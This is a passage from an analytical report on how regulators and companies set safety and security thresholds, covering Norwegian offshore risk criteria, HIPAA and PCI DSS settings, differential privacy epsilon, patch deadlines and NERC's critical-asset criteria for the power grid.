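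One reason for such a system is that a fixed limit can become a target. Abrahamsen and colleagues warn that companies focus on meeting the number and neglect whatever it leaves out. Early platforms were often very robust because engineers knew less and could calculate less. As companies gain experience, they come under pressure to cut safety margins, and they can use the criteria to show that the slimmer design is still acceptable. The evaluators ask whether anyone would build Troll A, a Norwegian gas platform, as robustly today.

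A cost-effectiveness test adapts to each platform, unlike a single number for all of them, but it also has open parameters, including the value of preventing a death. Haugen and Rausand report a figure of about 25 million Norwegian kroner in transport. For offshore work, the industry standard NORSOK Z-013 indicates 20 to 100 million, and the value may reach 500 million in extreme cases. A measure that costs 60 million and would prevent one death fails the test at 25 million and passes at 100 million. If the company picks the value, it has much the same incentive as when it picks the risk limit.

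The company also decides which measures to consider. Abrahamsen and colleagues say that in many projects, the search for improvements starts only after the design is largely finished. By then, a change that would have been cheap at the beginning is expensive, and the company can reject it as unreasonable.

### Limits set by the authorities in Britain

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines fixed limits with a case-by-case test. Haugen and Rausand describe its three zones of risk. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable and the company must reduce it. Below a lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable and the company does not have to reduce it further. Between the limits, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means carrying out a safety measure unless it can show that the cost would be unreasonable compared with the benefit. Norway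 has a similar duty to keep reducing risk, but no lower limit at which the duty ends.

HSE regards a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable for an accident that kills 50 or more people. If 100 sites were exactly at this limit, there would be one such accident every 50 years on average. In 2009, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compared HSE's limits for new buildings near hazardous plants with those of other countries. HSE's limit for the general population was a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million. Small groups who were not especially vulnerable could face up to 1 in 100,000, and the strictest limits, for places such as schools or large gatherings, were no lower than 1 in 10 million.

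An authority can give reasons for the risk limit it sets. The Danish agency noted that girls aged six to twelve have the lowest death rate in Denmark, slightly under 1 in 10,000 a year. It considered a risk of 1 in a million low enough because that adds only about 1% to their death rate.

The case-by-case test can also offset a company's tendency to count only part of the harm. When a risk is close to the upper limit, HSE wants the benefit of a safety measure multiplied by ten before it is compared with the cost. In the illustration above, a company that counts only a tenth of the harm but has to multiply it by ten would stop at a remaining harm of 10, the same level as society. The exact match depends on the numbers chosen, but the example shows that a rule can correct the company's incentive without fixing a level of risk.

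For decisions on land near hazardous plants, HSE itself calculates the risk using information from the company and the local authorities, so the company controls neither the limit nor the measurement. The Netherlands instead requires companies to use a single computer program with standard failure rates. This makes the results comparable, but installing extra safety equipment does not improve a plant's score.

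Britain is a less clear example for offshore oil. Abrahamsen and Aven cite the UK as a country where authorities write the criteria, as does the 2020 evaluation. But the evaluation's overview of practice in other countries lists only the ALARP principle for British oil and gas, and no criteria set by either the authorities or the companies. The British numbers are good evidence that an authority can set limits on risk, but not that doing so has made British platforms safer than Norwegian ones.

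### Norway's four options

In 2020, Abrahamsen and colleagues outlined three ways to regulate the criteria. The regulator, now called Havtil, says the consultancy Preventor produced its 2021 report on its own initiative. Its author, Vinnem, had argued against preset limits in 2005 but now proposed a fourth option with stricter ones. *Risikoakseptkriterier* (Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2023), which was written for the regulator and published by it in 2024, defined and compared all four options.

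| Option | Who sets the limits | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals only | Nobody has to; operators may | Show through broad assessments that safety is sound |
| 2. Intermediate | The regulator, for selected risks | Meet those limits; it need not write others |
| 3. Present system, improved | Mostly the operator | Justify the form and level of its limits |
| 4. Present system, stricter | The operator proposes, within levels the regulator specifies | Submit its limits for approval and tighten them over time |

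The second option is closest to what Abrahamsen and Aven recommended, because the regulator would set every compulsory limit. The fourth changes the incentive differently, by having the operator include its limits in the development plan that the authorities must approve. A weak limit could then delay or stop a whole project. The operator would still use its knowledge of the platform to set the limits, but the authorities could refuse them. The third option requires the operator to justify its limits better but leaves it with the same interest in weak ones.

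The 2020 evaluation called the third option the most interesting in practice, but said a firm recommendation would need much more work. It also advised the regulator to review which limits it should set itself, given the harm that falls on others, and named the risk to individuals as a candidate. Vinnem's (2021) presentation of the Preventor report, *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, pointed out that neither that report nor the 2020 evaluation had examined which policies had produced the industry's good results. Without that analysis, it is hard to tell how much the criteria have contributed to safety under any of the options.

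Havtil said in its summary of the third report that all four approaches have advantages and disadvantages. It said the work would help it decide how to follow up the criteria and write its requirements, but it did not announce a rule change with the report.

The industry standard has since changed. Bjørnsen and Røyksund (2025) examined the 2024 edition of NORSOK Z-013, which companies use to meet the regulator's requirements on risk assessment. Since the previous edition, the authorities had moved from defining risk mainly by probability to a broader definition that emphasises uncertainty. According to Aven and colleagues, the new edition draws on the thinking behind the second option. In one of their example criteria, the operator argues that its risk is no higher than the level already established in the industry. Such a criterion can take account of weak knowledge and possible surprises,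 which a single probability leaves out. But it compares each company with what the others have accepted, so if all of them bear too little of the harm, the safety level they share will be too low.

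## How organisations fill in security settings, and what defaults and deadlines change

Companies rarely publish their security settings, so outsiders know less about them than about the risk limits of Norwegian oil operators. Most of the evidence comes from regulators, consultants and auditors who have seen what organisations do when a rule leaves the choice to them. In US health care, that experience goes back more than twenty years.

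### "Addressable" safeguards in US health care

The Security Rule, issued in 2003 under HIPAA, a 1996 law, protects electronic health information. It binds health plans, most health-care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. These organisations must implement every safeguard labelled "required". They must also implement an "addressable" safeguard where that is reasonable and appropriate, and otherwise document why it is not and use an equivalent alternative. Encryption and automatic logoff are currently addressable. An organisation has more freedom with addressable safeguards than with NIST's blanks, because it judges whether it needs the safeguard.

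The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the rule, proposed in January 2025 to make nearly all the safeguards compulsory. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) explains that organisations had taken "addressable" to mean optional and had left out safeguards that would have been reasonable for them. HHS had been trying to correct this reading through guidance since 2004. It was also concerned that organisations had looked mainly at the cost of a safeguard, although the rule also requires them to consider how likely and serious the risks are.

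HHS bases this account on its enforcement work and its contacts with the organisations it regulates. Investigators mostly see organisations that have had a breach or a complaint, so their experience is weak evidence of how common the misreading is. An advisory committee had cited a survey in which most health-care organisations failed to maintain a comprehensive security programme. The survey does not isolate the effect of the flexible wording, because organisations with poor programmes may neglect required safeguards too. In 2022 the committee recommended a smaller change than the one HHS later proposed. It would have required organisations to implement either a safeguard or a documented alternative to it.

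In a case about the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, a court also interpreted the rule's phrase "technical policies and procedures" as written policies on technical matters, whereas HHS had meant the technology as well. HHS now proposes to require organisations to "deploy" technical controls, which would make it harder to comply only by writing policies.

### The limits HHS would fix

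The proposal would add time limits to many of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Proposed limit | What the organisation would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software patches | 15 days for a critical risk, 30 for a high risk | How serious the risk is, and the deadline for all other patches |
| Ending a departing worker's access | One hour | Whether to act sooner |
| Restoring systems after a loss | Written procedures for doing so within 72 hours, for critical systems | Which systems are critical |
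| Training new staff | 30 days after they first have access | Most of the content |
| Logging off inactive users | None | Any "reasonable and appropriate" time |
| Blocking repeated failed logins | None | Any "reasonable and appropriate" number |

HHS would set the patch deadlines and the 72-hour limit, but the organisation would judge when they apply. It rates each risk in its own analysis, so a hospital struggling to patch a flaw within 15 days could rate it high instead of critical and gain another 15 days. If it rated the flaw as moderate, it could set the deadline itself. The 72-hour limit has a similar weakness because it applies only to systems that the organisation has classed as critical.

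Some of this freedom is justified. A patch can break a medical device, for example, and HHS would allow an exception where the only available patch would harm the security or availability of patient data. The organisation would have to document the exception at the time and protect the system in another way. The case for letting organisations choose how many failed logins to allow is weaker, because the Defense Department set a single maximum for all its contractors.

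For some safeguards, HHS would rely on outside experts. Passwords would have to follow the current recommendations of "authoritative sources", and encryption would have to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards". This lets the requirements change without a new rule, but the draft does not name the sources. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), written on behalf of health-record software companies, objects that organisations would have to guess what compliance means and that enforcement would be uneven. The association wants HHS to name a set of health-care security practices that the department develops with industry. HHS and industry would then need to update those practices more regularly, since the main publications date from 2023.

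None of these limits was in force in late 2026. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The comments included a request from life insurers to reconsider the specific time periods, HIT Consultant reports. HHS had estimated the first-year cost at about $9.3 billion, according to the National Law Review.

In mid-2026 HHS moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine predicts in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Another firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), thinks the most likely outcome is a substantially revised rule in July 2027. HHS confirms in *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to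 Strengthen Cybersecurity* that the current rule remains in effect during the rulemaking, so "addressable" safeguards remain addressable.

### Payment cards: a number with a reason attached

The payment card industry requires more justification. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to shops, payment processors and others that handle card data. Version 4 lets them choose how often to carry out certain tasks if they document a "targeted risk analysis". The analysis must identify what the task protects, the threats to it and the factors that make an attack more likely or more harmful. It must also justify the chosen frequency, and the firm must review it at least once a year. Firms have had to carry out these analyses since 31 March 2025.

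The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, lists nine requirements of this kind in its guidance *PCI DSS v4.x* (2023) and suggests a value for each, such as daily malware scans, weekly reviews of lower-priority activity logs, monthly inspections of card readers and a new password every three months for accounts that software uses. These suggestions are weaker than defaults because none applies automatically, and a firm that adopts one still has to write the analysis.

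The exception is a check for tampering with online payment pages, where criminals can insert code that copies card numbers. A firm can run this check at least every seven days or write an analysis to support a different frequency. Weekly is therefore a true default, and firms that choose it avoid writing the analysis. In *Must I TRA?*, the security consultancy TrustedSec expects many firms to skip the analysis because they will check at least weekly, often with services that test the page every few minutes. This is a consultant's impression rather than a measurement, and cheap automated tools may explain the choice as well as the default does.

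The interval matters because the criminals copy cards until somebody notices the tampering. Suppose a shop takes 1,000 card payments a day and each check reliably finds any tampering. If the tampering begins at a random moment, a weekly check finds it after 3.5 days on average, when the criminals have copied about 3,500 cards. With a check every 30 days, the average is about 15,000 cards. Cardholders and their banks bear some of the resulting loss, so the shop may not count all of it when deciding how often to check.

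Where the standard does state a frequency, a firm cannot use this kind of analysis to justify doing the task less often. It needs either a documented constraint and a compensating safeguard, or a customised control that gives at least equivalent protection. It needs no analysis to do the task more often. The burden of proof therefore falls on firms that want a weaker value, unlike when a standard simply leaves the value blank.

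How much this achieves depends on the assessor. Under the guidance, assessors check that the analysis contains every required element, including a justification of the frequency and an account of how it addresses the firm's risk. This is a fuller check than under NIST's procedure, where assessors check only that a number exists, but an assessor could still accept a poor argument that covers every element. TrustedSec warns firms against starting with the frequency they want and working backwards with unsourced data. It also advises them not to try to justify taking more than a year to fix a lower-risk flaw, because they could have trouble demonstrating compliance. If assessors object to such periods, they are applying a limit that the standard does not state.

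The standard is stricter about systems that face the internet. *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a presentation by Young, a manager at the council, contrasts two kinds of scan for software flaws. On internal systems, the firm's own staff can run the scan, and the firm handles each flaw according to the risk it has assigned to it. On internet-facing systems, the council sets the threshold and a vendor it has approved runs the scan. The firm fails if any flaw scores above 3.9 on a common ten-point severity scale. A flaw with a score of 5 therefore causes the firm to fail the external scan. If the firm ranks the same flaw on an internal server as a medium risk, the council's guidance suggests fixing it within three months.

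### Missing numbers and missed numbers

Inspectors general, the independent auditors of US government agencies, grade information security every year on a five-level scale that distinguishes agencies that never chose a value from those that chose one and did not keep to it. An agency without formal policies is at the lowest level, "ad hoc". One that has written policies but does not follow them consistently is at the second, "defined". An agency that follows its policies consistently reaches the third. Auditors generally regard security as effective only from the fourth level, where the agency also measures how well its policies work.

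The grades cover whole areas of security, such as managing users' access, so a low grade can reflect many problems besides a setting left blank. An agency can also earn a third-level grade while consistently enforcing a lax value. The grades are better evidence of whether agencies follow their own policies than of whether they choose good values.

### Differential privacy: one number that decides the protection

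Differential privacy is a mathematical method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual. It adds random noise, and an open parameter called epsilon (ε) determines how much. Formally, take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data. A procedure *M* satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

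One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε). This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 1.2 million at ε = 14, where the guarantee offers almost no protection in practice.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain patient has a disease, and already knows everything else in the dataset. The attacker's odds are 1 to 99, and a published result can multiply them by at most exp(ε). The attacker may also try to recover an exact count, such as the number of patients with the disease. A standard method adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. Rounding the published figure gives the true count whenever the noise is smaller than one half, which happens with probability 1 − exp(−ε/2).

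| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach | Chance that rounding reveals the exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 39% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% | 92% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The third column shows the worst case, and the real loss of privacy can be much smaller. But an organisation that chooses 14 guarantees almost no privacy, and it can advertise "differential privacy" just as one that chooses 1 can.

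The period over which data is collected also matters, because the ε values add up. Someone who contributes data every day at ε = 1 has a total ε of 14 after two weeks, which is a much weaker guarantee. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, examined how Apple's software collected data such as new words and emoji use. Each item that a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16, renewed daily.

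The US Census Bureau chose an ε of 17.14, under a slightly looser version of the definition, for data about people in the files that states use to redraw voting districts after the 2020 census. It had raised the value after data users complained that earlier test versions were too inaccurate. The value is not directly comparable with Apple's, because Apple's software added noise before the data left the user's computer, while the bureau collected true answers and added noise to what it published. The bureau also announced its value, so critics could argue about it, whereas outside researchers had to work out Apple's from the software.

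Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed practitioners for *Differential Privacy in Practice* and found no consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public registry in which organisations would record their ε values and other details of their systems. Others could then learn from these choices, and unusually high values would be easier to spot. A registry would not help much if every company in an industry had a high value, since each could justify its own by citing the others.

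NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226, 2025) explains how to judge a claim of differential privacy, including what ε means and which mistakes can undermine the claim. It does not set a maximum ε. A single maximum would be hard to defend for both a national census and a phone keyboard, but the differences between such uses are less of an obstacle to requiring organisations to publish the ε they use.

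### How much defaults change choices

A rule-maker can supply a default even if nobody can agree on a maximum. Research on other kinds of decision suggests that defaults can have a large effect. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The studies compared people who had to opt in to an option with people who had it unless they opted out, as in organ donation. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option when they have to opt in, an effect of that size would correspond to roughly three-quarters keeping it when they have to opt out.

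The individual studies mostly make fair comparisons, because the groups face the same options and only the default differs. The effects varied a lot, though, and were larger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt that they already had the option. Studies with striking results are also easier to publish. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of many kinds of nudge, including defaults, and found an average effect of 0.43. Maier and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the data to correct for missing studies and reduced the average to 0.04. That correction does not apply directly to defaults, which tend to work better than other nudges, but 0.68 may well be too high.

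Security companies have reported large improvements from switching protections on by default. In 2019 Microsoft began giving new business customers a set of default protections, including a second proof of identity at login. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for All Organizations in the World*, reported that organisations with these settings had 80% less account compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the organisations with the settings were often newer, and those that had switched them off may have differed in other ways that affected their risk.

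Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* (2022) describes a similar change for individuals. Google enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification and reported a 50% fall in compromised accounts among them. This is a closer comparison because it covers the same group of users, but Google started with accounts that already had suitable backup details, and attacks can rise or fall for other reasons. In both cases, the default led more people to use a protection and the protection stopped attacks, so the results combine the two effects. A default number of days for closing old accounts would probably do less, even if every company kept it, because old accounts are a smaller part of the problem.

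There is little direct evidence on open parameters in security standards. The studies above concern individuals' choices, or products that arrive with a protection already on. A company filling in a NIST parameter has specialists, a budget and often a consultant, and it must enter a value. It may be less likely than a consumer to accept a suggested value without thinking, but it may also welcome one, since a value from the authority is easy to defend to an assessor. A good test would give similar companies versions of the same standard that leave the parameter blank, supply a default or set a minimum, then compare the values they chose and the break-ins that followed.

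### What outside deadlines change

There is more evidence on deadlines for fixing software flaws, because outsiders can scan the internet and see which flaws remain. In 2019, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding directive that gave US civilian agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones, the same deadlines that HHS later proposed for health care. CISA scanned the systems itself and based the deadlines on a standard severity score, so an agency could not gain time by rating a flaw as less serious, whereas a hospital could under the HHS proposal.

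A directive in November 2021 added a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using. CISA set a deadline for fixing each flaw, normally two weeks for recent ones. Companies and local governments could use the catalogue but did not have to meet its deadlines.

In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (2023), CISA reported that agencies fixed catalogued flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Differences in staff or budget cannot explain the gap, because the same agencies fixed both kinds of flaw. But deadlines may not explain all of it either, since a security team has good reason to hurry when attackers are already using a flaw.

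For *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, the security ratings company Bitsight (2024) scanned organisations around the world, most of which had no obligation to follow the directive. These organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a catalogued flaw and 621 days to fix other flaws. Much of this difference therefore arises without a binding deadline, perhaps because busy teams use the catalogue to decide what to fix first, or because catalogued flaws get more publicity anyway.

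Bitsight also found that federal agencies met CISA's dates for the same flaws more often than other organisations did. This supports the view that binding deadlines speed up repairs, especially when combined with the gap between 174 days and a normal due date of two weeks. However, CISA also scans agencies' systems and reports on their progress, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of being checked. Agencies may also have larger security teams than a typical company.

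A stricter study would compare how quickly agencies and similar companies repaired flaws of the same severity and age before and after November 2021. If repairs sped up more at the agencies, the directive would be the most likely explanation.

### Where defaults stop working

A default mainly affects people who are busy, unsure or indifferent, and has much less effect on a party that gains from a different value and will work to get it. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks responded when US regulators changed the overdraft default in 2010. Banks could no longer charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and most debit card payments unless the customer opted in. They earned a lot from these fees, so they marketed the option hard and made it easy to accept. Many of the customers who overdrew most often, and so paid the most, opted in.

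The banks had to persuade their customers to leave the default. A company that fills in its own security setting needs nobody's agreement, so an ordinary default should restrain it even less. A payment processor that would save money by inspecting its card readers twice a year can write an analysis to support that frequency. An assessor can challenge the analysis, but if the assessor accepts it, the company has needed only some paperwork to leave the default. A minimum frequency would rule out that choice. Bank supervisors eventually added a similar minimum to the capital requirements that banks calculated with their own models.

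## When power companies decided which of their assets were critical

The first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American power grid let each company decide which of its power plants, substations and control centres were critical. Most of the standards applied only to computer systems that supported the critical facilities. This gave power companies more discretion than a payment processor has, since a processor can choose to inspect its card readers too rarely but still has to inspect them.

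### A list that determined every other duty

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. According to FERC, the only cybersecurity standard until June 2006 was voluntary, and companies certified the security of their own control centres. In January 2008 FERC approved eight mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-009.

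CIP-002 required each company to take three steps:

1. Write a risk-based method for deciding which facilities are critical. The standard named types of facility to consider, but the company decided how to judge them.
2. Apply the method every year to produce a list of critical assets. NERC defined these as facilities, systems and equipment whose loss or degradation "would affect the reliability or operability" of the grid.
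3. List the computer systems essential to those assets. A system counted only if it had a dial-up connection or used a routable protocol, which lets data travel between networks.

The other seven standards, on matters such as staff training, physical security and recovery plans, protected the systems on the final list, so a company that found no critical assets in the second step had very little left to do. Power Magazine reports that many generating facilities had virtually no obligations under these early versions. Companies could also shorten the final list by avoiding routable protocols, which according to the magazine was enough to exclude a wide range of equipment.

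A company that listed a plant as critical took on costs and the risk of penalties, while a blackout would mostly harm other people. Companies therefore had much the same incentive to set a weak limit as in offshore oil. The penalties did little to offset this incentive. NERC's scale for grading violations covered a company that produced no list, but not one that left a critical asset off its list, according to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011). A company therefore risked less by submitting an empty list than by submitting none. FERC objected when NERC proposed to keep this wording, and approved the scale in 2012 only with modifications.

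### What companies listed in 2008

NERC surveyed companies on their compliance with CIP-002 from July to December 2008. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, reported that 31% of separate companies had listed at least one critical asset and 23% at least one critical computer system. Of the owners and operators of power plants, 29% had listed a critical asset, compared with just under 63% of the owners of transmission lines and substations.

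Assante said part of this was to be expected, because most of the smaller companies registered with NERC own nothing that deserves the highest priority, and the standards were meant to concentrate protection on the facilities that matter most. The low figures for plant and transmission owners worried him more. He said NERC would examine whether 73% of the companies in two groups that together included many of those owners could really have nothing whose loss would affect the grid.

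The percentages cannot settle this because they count companies rather than facilities. If one company owns every important plant in a region and lists them all, while nine small companies correctly list nothing, the survey result is 10%. A company that lists only one of the 40 substations it should have listed counts as a success. Later evidence was more direct. A 2009 survey found that companies had classed only half of all substations rated at 300 kilovolts or more as critical, and regional differences in the results suggested that companies were applying the standard inconsistently. NERC also reviewed the methods of many companies of different sizes and concluded that they generally failed to identify all critical assets.

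Some of these omissions may have been honest. Engineers design the grid to survive the worst single failure, so they are used to assuming it can run without any one facility. Assante pointed out that this reasoning fails for cyberattacks, because an attacker can reach many facilities at once and can misuse equipment as well as disable it. Suppose a region can survive the sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts (MW), and three companies each run a 600 MW plant. Each company can correctly conclude that the grid would survive without its plant, but an attacker who gets into all three can remove 1,800 MW, which is more than the region can survive losing.

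### Starting from "in scope" or "out of scope"

Assante suspected that some companies had used an "add in" approach, which starts by assuming that no asset is critical. He thought a "rule out" approach might work better, with a company treating every asset as critical until it had shown otherwise.

Whether a company starts with an empty list of critical assets or a full one, it ends up with the same list if it examines everything thoroughly and honestly. The results differ when the evidence is unclear or nobody has done the work. If the list starts empty, a substation that nobody has examined stays unprotected, and an auditor may find no record of a decision about it. If the list starts full, the substation stays protected until somebody writes down why it is not critical, and the auditor can test that reason. The payment card industry places a similar burden of proof on firms that want to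 check their payment pages less than once a week.

Ruling assets out takes more work, because companies must examine or protect many facilities that turn out to matter little. Companies also still have an incentive to keep their lists short, and can do so by writing a poor justification for each exclusion. Assante only recommended the approach. He asked companies to review their methods and lists, and told them audits would begin in July 2009.

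Outside review of the lists could have helped under either approach. FERC had asked for it in its 2008 order, as the ISO/RTO Council (2011), an association of grid operators, noted in its comments on the next version of the standard. In 2011 FERC was still urging NERC to provide a way for outsiders to review and approve the lists.

### Seventeen fixed criteria

NERC first tried issuing guidance on how to identify critical assets. In February 2011 it proposed Version 4 of the standards, which would replace the companies' own methods with a checklist of 17 bright-line criteria. Each company would go through the checklist every year. The table gives some examples.

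| Facility | When it is critical |
|---|---|
| Power plant | Its units can generate 1,500 MW or more at one location |
| Transmission equipment | It operates at 500 kilovolts or more |
| Other high-voltage substations | They operate at 300 kilovolts or more and connect at that level to at least three others |
| Units that can restart the grid after a blackout | The grid operator's restoration plan includes them |
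| Control centre for several power plants | The plants can generate 1,500 MW or more in total |

FERC approved the criteria in April 2012 in Order 761, *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*. It reasoned that the criteria would catch assets that companies had missed, end the use of company-written methods that generally did not work well enough, and make the lists clearer and more consistent. In its 2011 proposal, FERC had also argued that a connected grid is only as secure as its weakest link. A company with a lax method could therefore endanger companies with strict ones. Uniform criteria would also make audits easier, because auditors would no longer have to assess a different method at every company.

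An industry survey projected that the number of control centres listed as critical would rise from 425 to 553. FERC gave the new figure as 74% of the total, but the survey's own counts, with 201 control centres still unlisted, give 73%. Listed substations at 500 kilovolts or more were projected to rise from 270 to 437. But fewer small generators would qualify, and some assets that companies had already listed as critical would drop out.

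The survey also showed that companies could misread a fixed test. The criterion for restart units covered every unit in a restoration plan, but companies classed only 93% of them as critical. NERC thought confusion over the term might be partly why, and planned to explain it before the criteria took effect.

### Objections to the criteria

Hydro-Québec and NV Energy, two electricity companies, opposed Version 4. Hydro-Québec objected that voltage and megawatts do not show how much the grid depends on a facility, and suggested keeping the companies' methods alongside the fixed criteria. NV Energy saw no technical justification for the numbers. It said its radial lines, which branch off the main network to supply an area, could operate at 500 kilovolts and so count as critical, even though the wider grid did not rely on them.

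FERC replied that NERC had explained where its numbers came from. NERC had based the 1,500 MW threshold on the largest reserves that grid operators in each region keep for sudden losses of power. The threshold was therefore related to what the grid could withstand, although losses well below 1,500 MW could cause problems for grids with smaller reserves. About 146 generators in the United States, with 29% of the country's generating capacity, would meet the criterion.

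FERC did not answer the point about radial lines in detail. It said that Version 4 would improve protection for facilities that clearly needed it, and that its main concern was that the criteria covered too little. This reply is reasonable if protecting a facility needlessly does far less harm than missing one that needs protection, but it does not show that 500 kilovolts was the right threshold. A size threshold is easy to check but only roughly indicates danger, and the computing-power thresholds in AI law have the same problem.

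FERC shared some of the doubts. In 2011 it suggested basing future criteria on what a computer system is connected to and what damage it could do, rather than on the size of a facility. It also warned that a public cutoff between protected and unprotected facilities may show attackers which facilities to target.

A few criteria relied on the judgement of someone other than the asset's owner. For example, a generator counted as critical if grid planners had found it necessary for long-term reliability. Grid operators complained that planners had too little guidance and that a generator's owner could not appeal. FERC answered that planners already made these findings under other standards, for purposes unrelated to cybersecurity. Relying on planners helps the regulator, because a planner who does not pay for a plant's security has little reason to shorten the list of critical assets. MISO,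 a grid operator, feared that owners would shut such units down before planners could designate them. FERC did not think the rule would create that incentive, since owners could seek to recover compliance costs through their rates.

### From Version 4 to Version 5

Version 4 never took effect. It was due to start on 1 October 2014, according to the National Law Review's *Electric Reliability Actions November 21 2013 Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2013). But in November 2013 FERC approved Version 5 and let companies move to it directly from Version 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Version 5 CIP Reliability Standards* (2013). The rise to 553 control centres therefore remained a forecast and is not evidence of what the criteria achieved.

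Companies could rely on their own methods for more than seven years after Assante's letter, until Version 5 took effect. FERC postponed its start for the more important systems from April to July 2016, according to Balch's *FERC Grants Extension for Implementation of CIP Version 5 Reliability Standards* (2016).

Version 5 kept fixed criteria but used them to sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact. Only control centres can have high-impact systems, and systems at power plants are rated medium or low. Every generating facility in the main grid had to meet at least some requirements. A company could no longer avoid the standards by listing no critical assets, although it could still benefit considerably from a low rating.

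### Splitting a plant to stay below the line

The criterion for power plants lets owners change a plant's rating by redesigning its controls. Even at a plant that generates more than 1,500 MW, a control system has medium impact only if it could disrupt units totalling at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. The other systems are low impact. Owners of large plants can therefore divide the controls so that no system reaches that threshold, a practice engineers call a unit split.

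At a plant with four 500 MW units, a single system that controls all four can affect 2,000 MW and has medium impact. If the owner instead installs two systems that each control two units, neither can affect more than 1,000 MW, and both have low impact. If one system controlled three units and the other controlled one, the first would still have medium impact, because it could affect 1,500 MW, which is the threshold.

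NERC's test concerns how each system can affect the units, so an owner can't rely on a network diagram that shows separate boxes. The owner has to check every shared system and every combination of units it could disrupt. NERC gives the example of a system that controls a plant's coal supply, which may fall outside the test because the units may keep running for more than 15 minutes without it. Losing a shared supply of compressed air or cooling water may stop several units much sooner.

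Engineers also have to trace the signal cables and check the control programs, since a controller reserved for one unit may carry a signal that another unit needs. If they find a dependency that could affect 1,500 MW, they can rewire the plant, rewrite the program or accept the medium rating for that system. An auditor verifying the split has to follow this analysis. The 1,500 MW threshold is fixed, but the owner's engineers are the first to judge whether a system "could" affect that much generation.

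Separating a plant's shared systems is not always worthwhile. An owner who cannot separate even one of them may still need much of the security programme, including background checks, training and audits. Separation makes more sense at an older plant with few digital controls, or when the owner is replacing the controls anyway.

A split can be both a way to avoid requirements and a real reduction in risk. An invented example shows why. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into a system with medium-level protection and a 3% chance with low-level protection. The 2,000 MW plant above then faces these risks:

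| Design | Chance of losing all 2,000 MW | Chance of losing only 1,000 MW | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, medium protection | 1% | 0% | 20 MW |
| Two systems, low protection, independent break-ins | 0.09% | 5.8% | 60 MW |
| Two systems, low protection, one break-in opens both | 3% | 0% | 60 MW |

In the second row the average loss triples, but a grid with 1,500 MW in reserve can survive the loss of 1,000 MW. Only the loss of the whole plant threatens the grid, and that is 11 times less likely than before. In the third row, losing the whole plant is three times more likely than before. This could happen if the plant's two systems share a software flaw or passwords, or if technicians connect the same laptop to both. Because the criterion applies to each system separately, two nearly identical systems could pass.

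An owner could split the controls and keep the medium-level protection, which would be safer than any of the three designs, but the owner would get no credit for this under the standard. A regulator could change this by requiring owners to show that one attack would not work on both systems, or by strengthening the requirements for low-impact systems.

### The criteria in 2026

FERC took the second course in March 2026, when it approved new controls for low-impact systems, including verifying remote users' identities and protecting their login details. FERC (2026) explained that a coordinated attack on many such systems could have a much greater effect than an attack on one. The new rules raise the minimum protection for every system below the medium-impact threshold, including those at plants that have split their controls, and reduce what an owner saves by staying below it.

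On the same day, FERC approved a new version of the criteria themselves. *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) sets a threshold for control centres that run transmission networks. Each line between substations earns points according to its voltage, and a total of 6,000 points separates medium from low impact. An exclusion allows a lower rating for local networks that mainly supply their own customers and pass little power on to others. The exclusion fits NV Energy's 2011 complaint that voltage alone can exaggerate a facility's importance.

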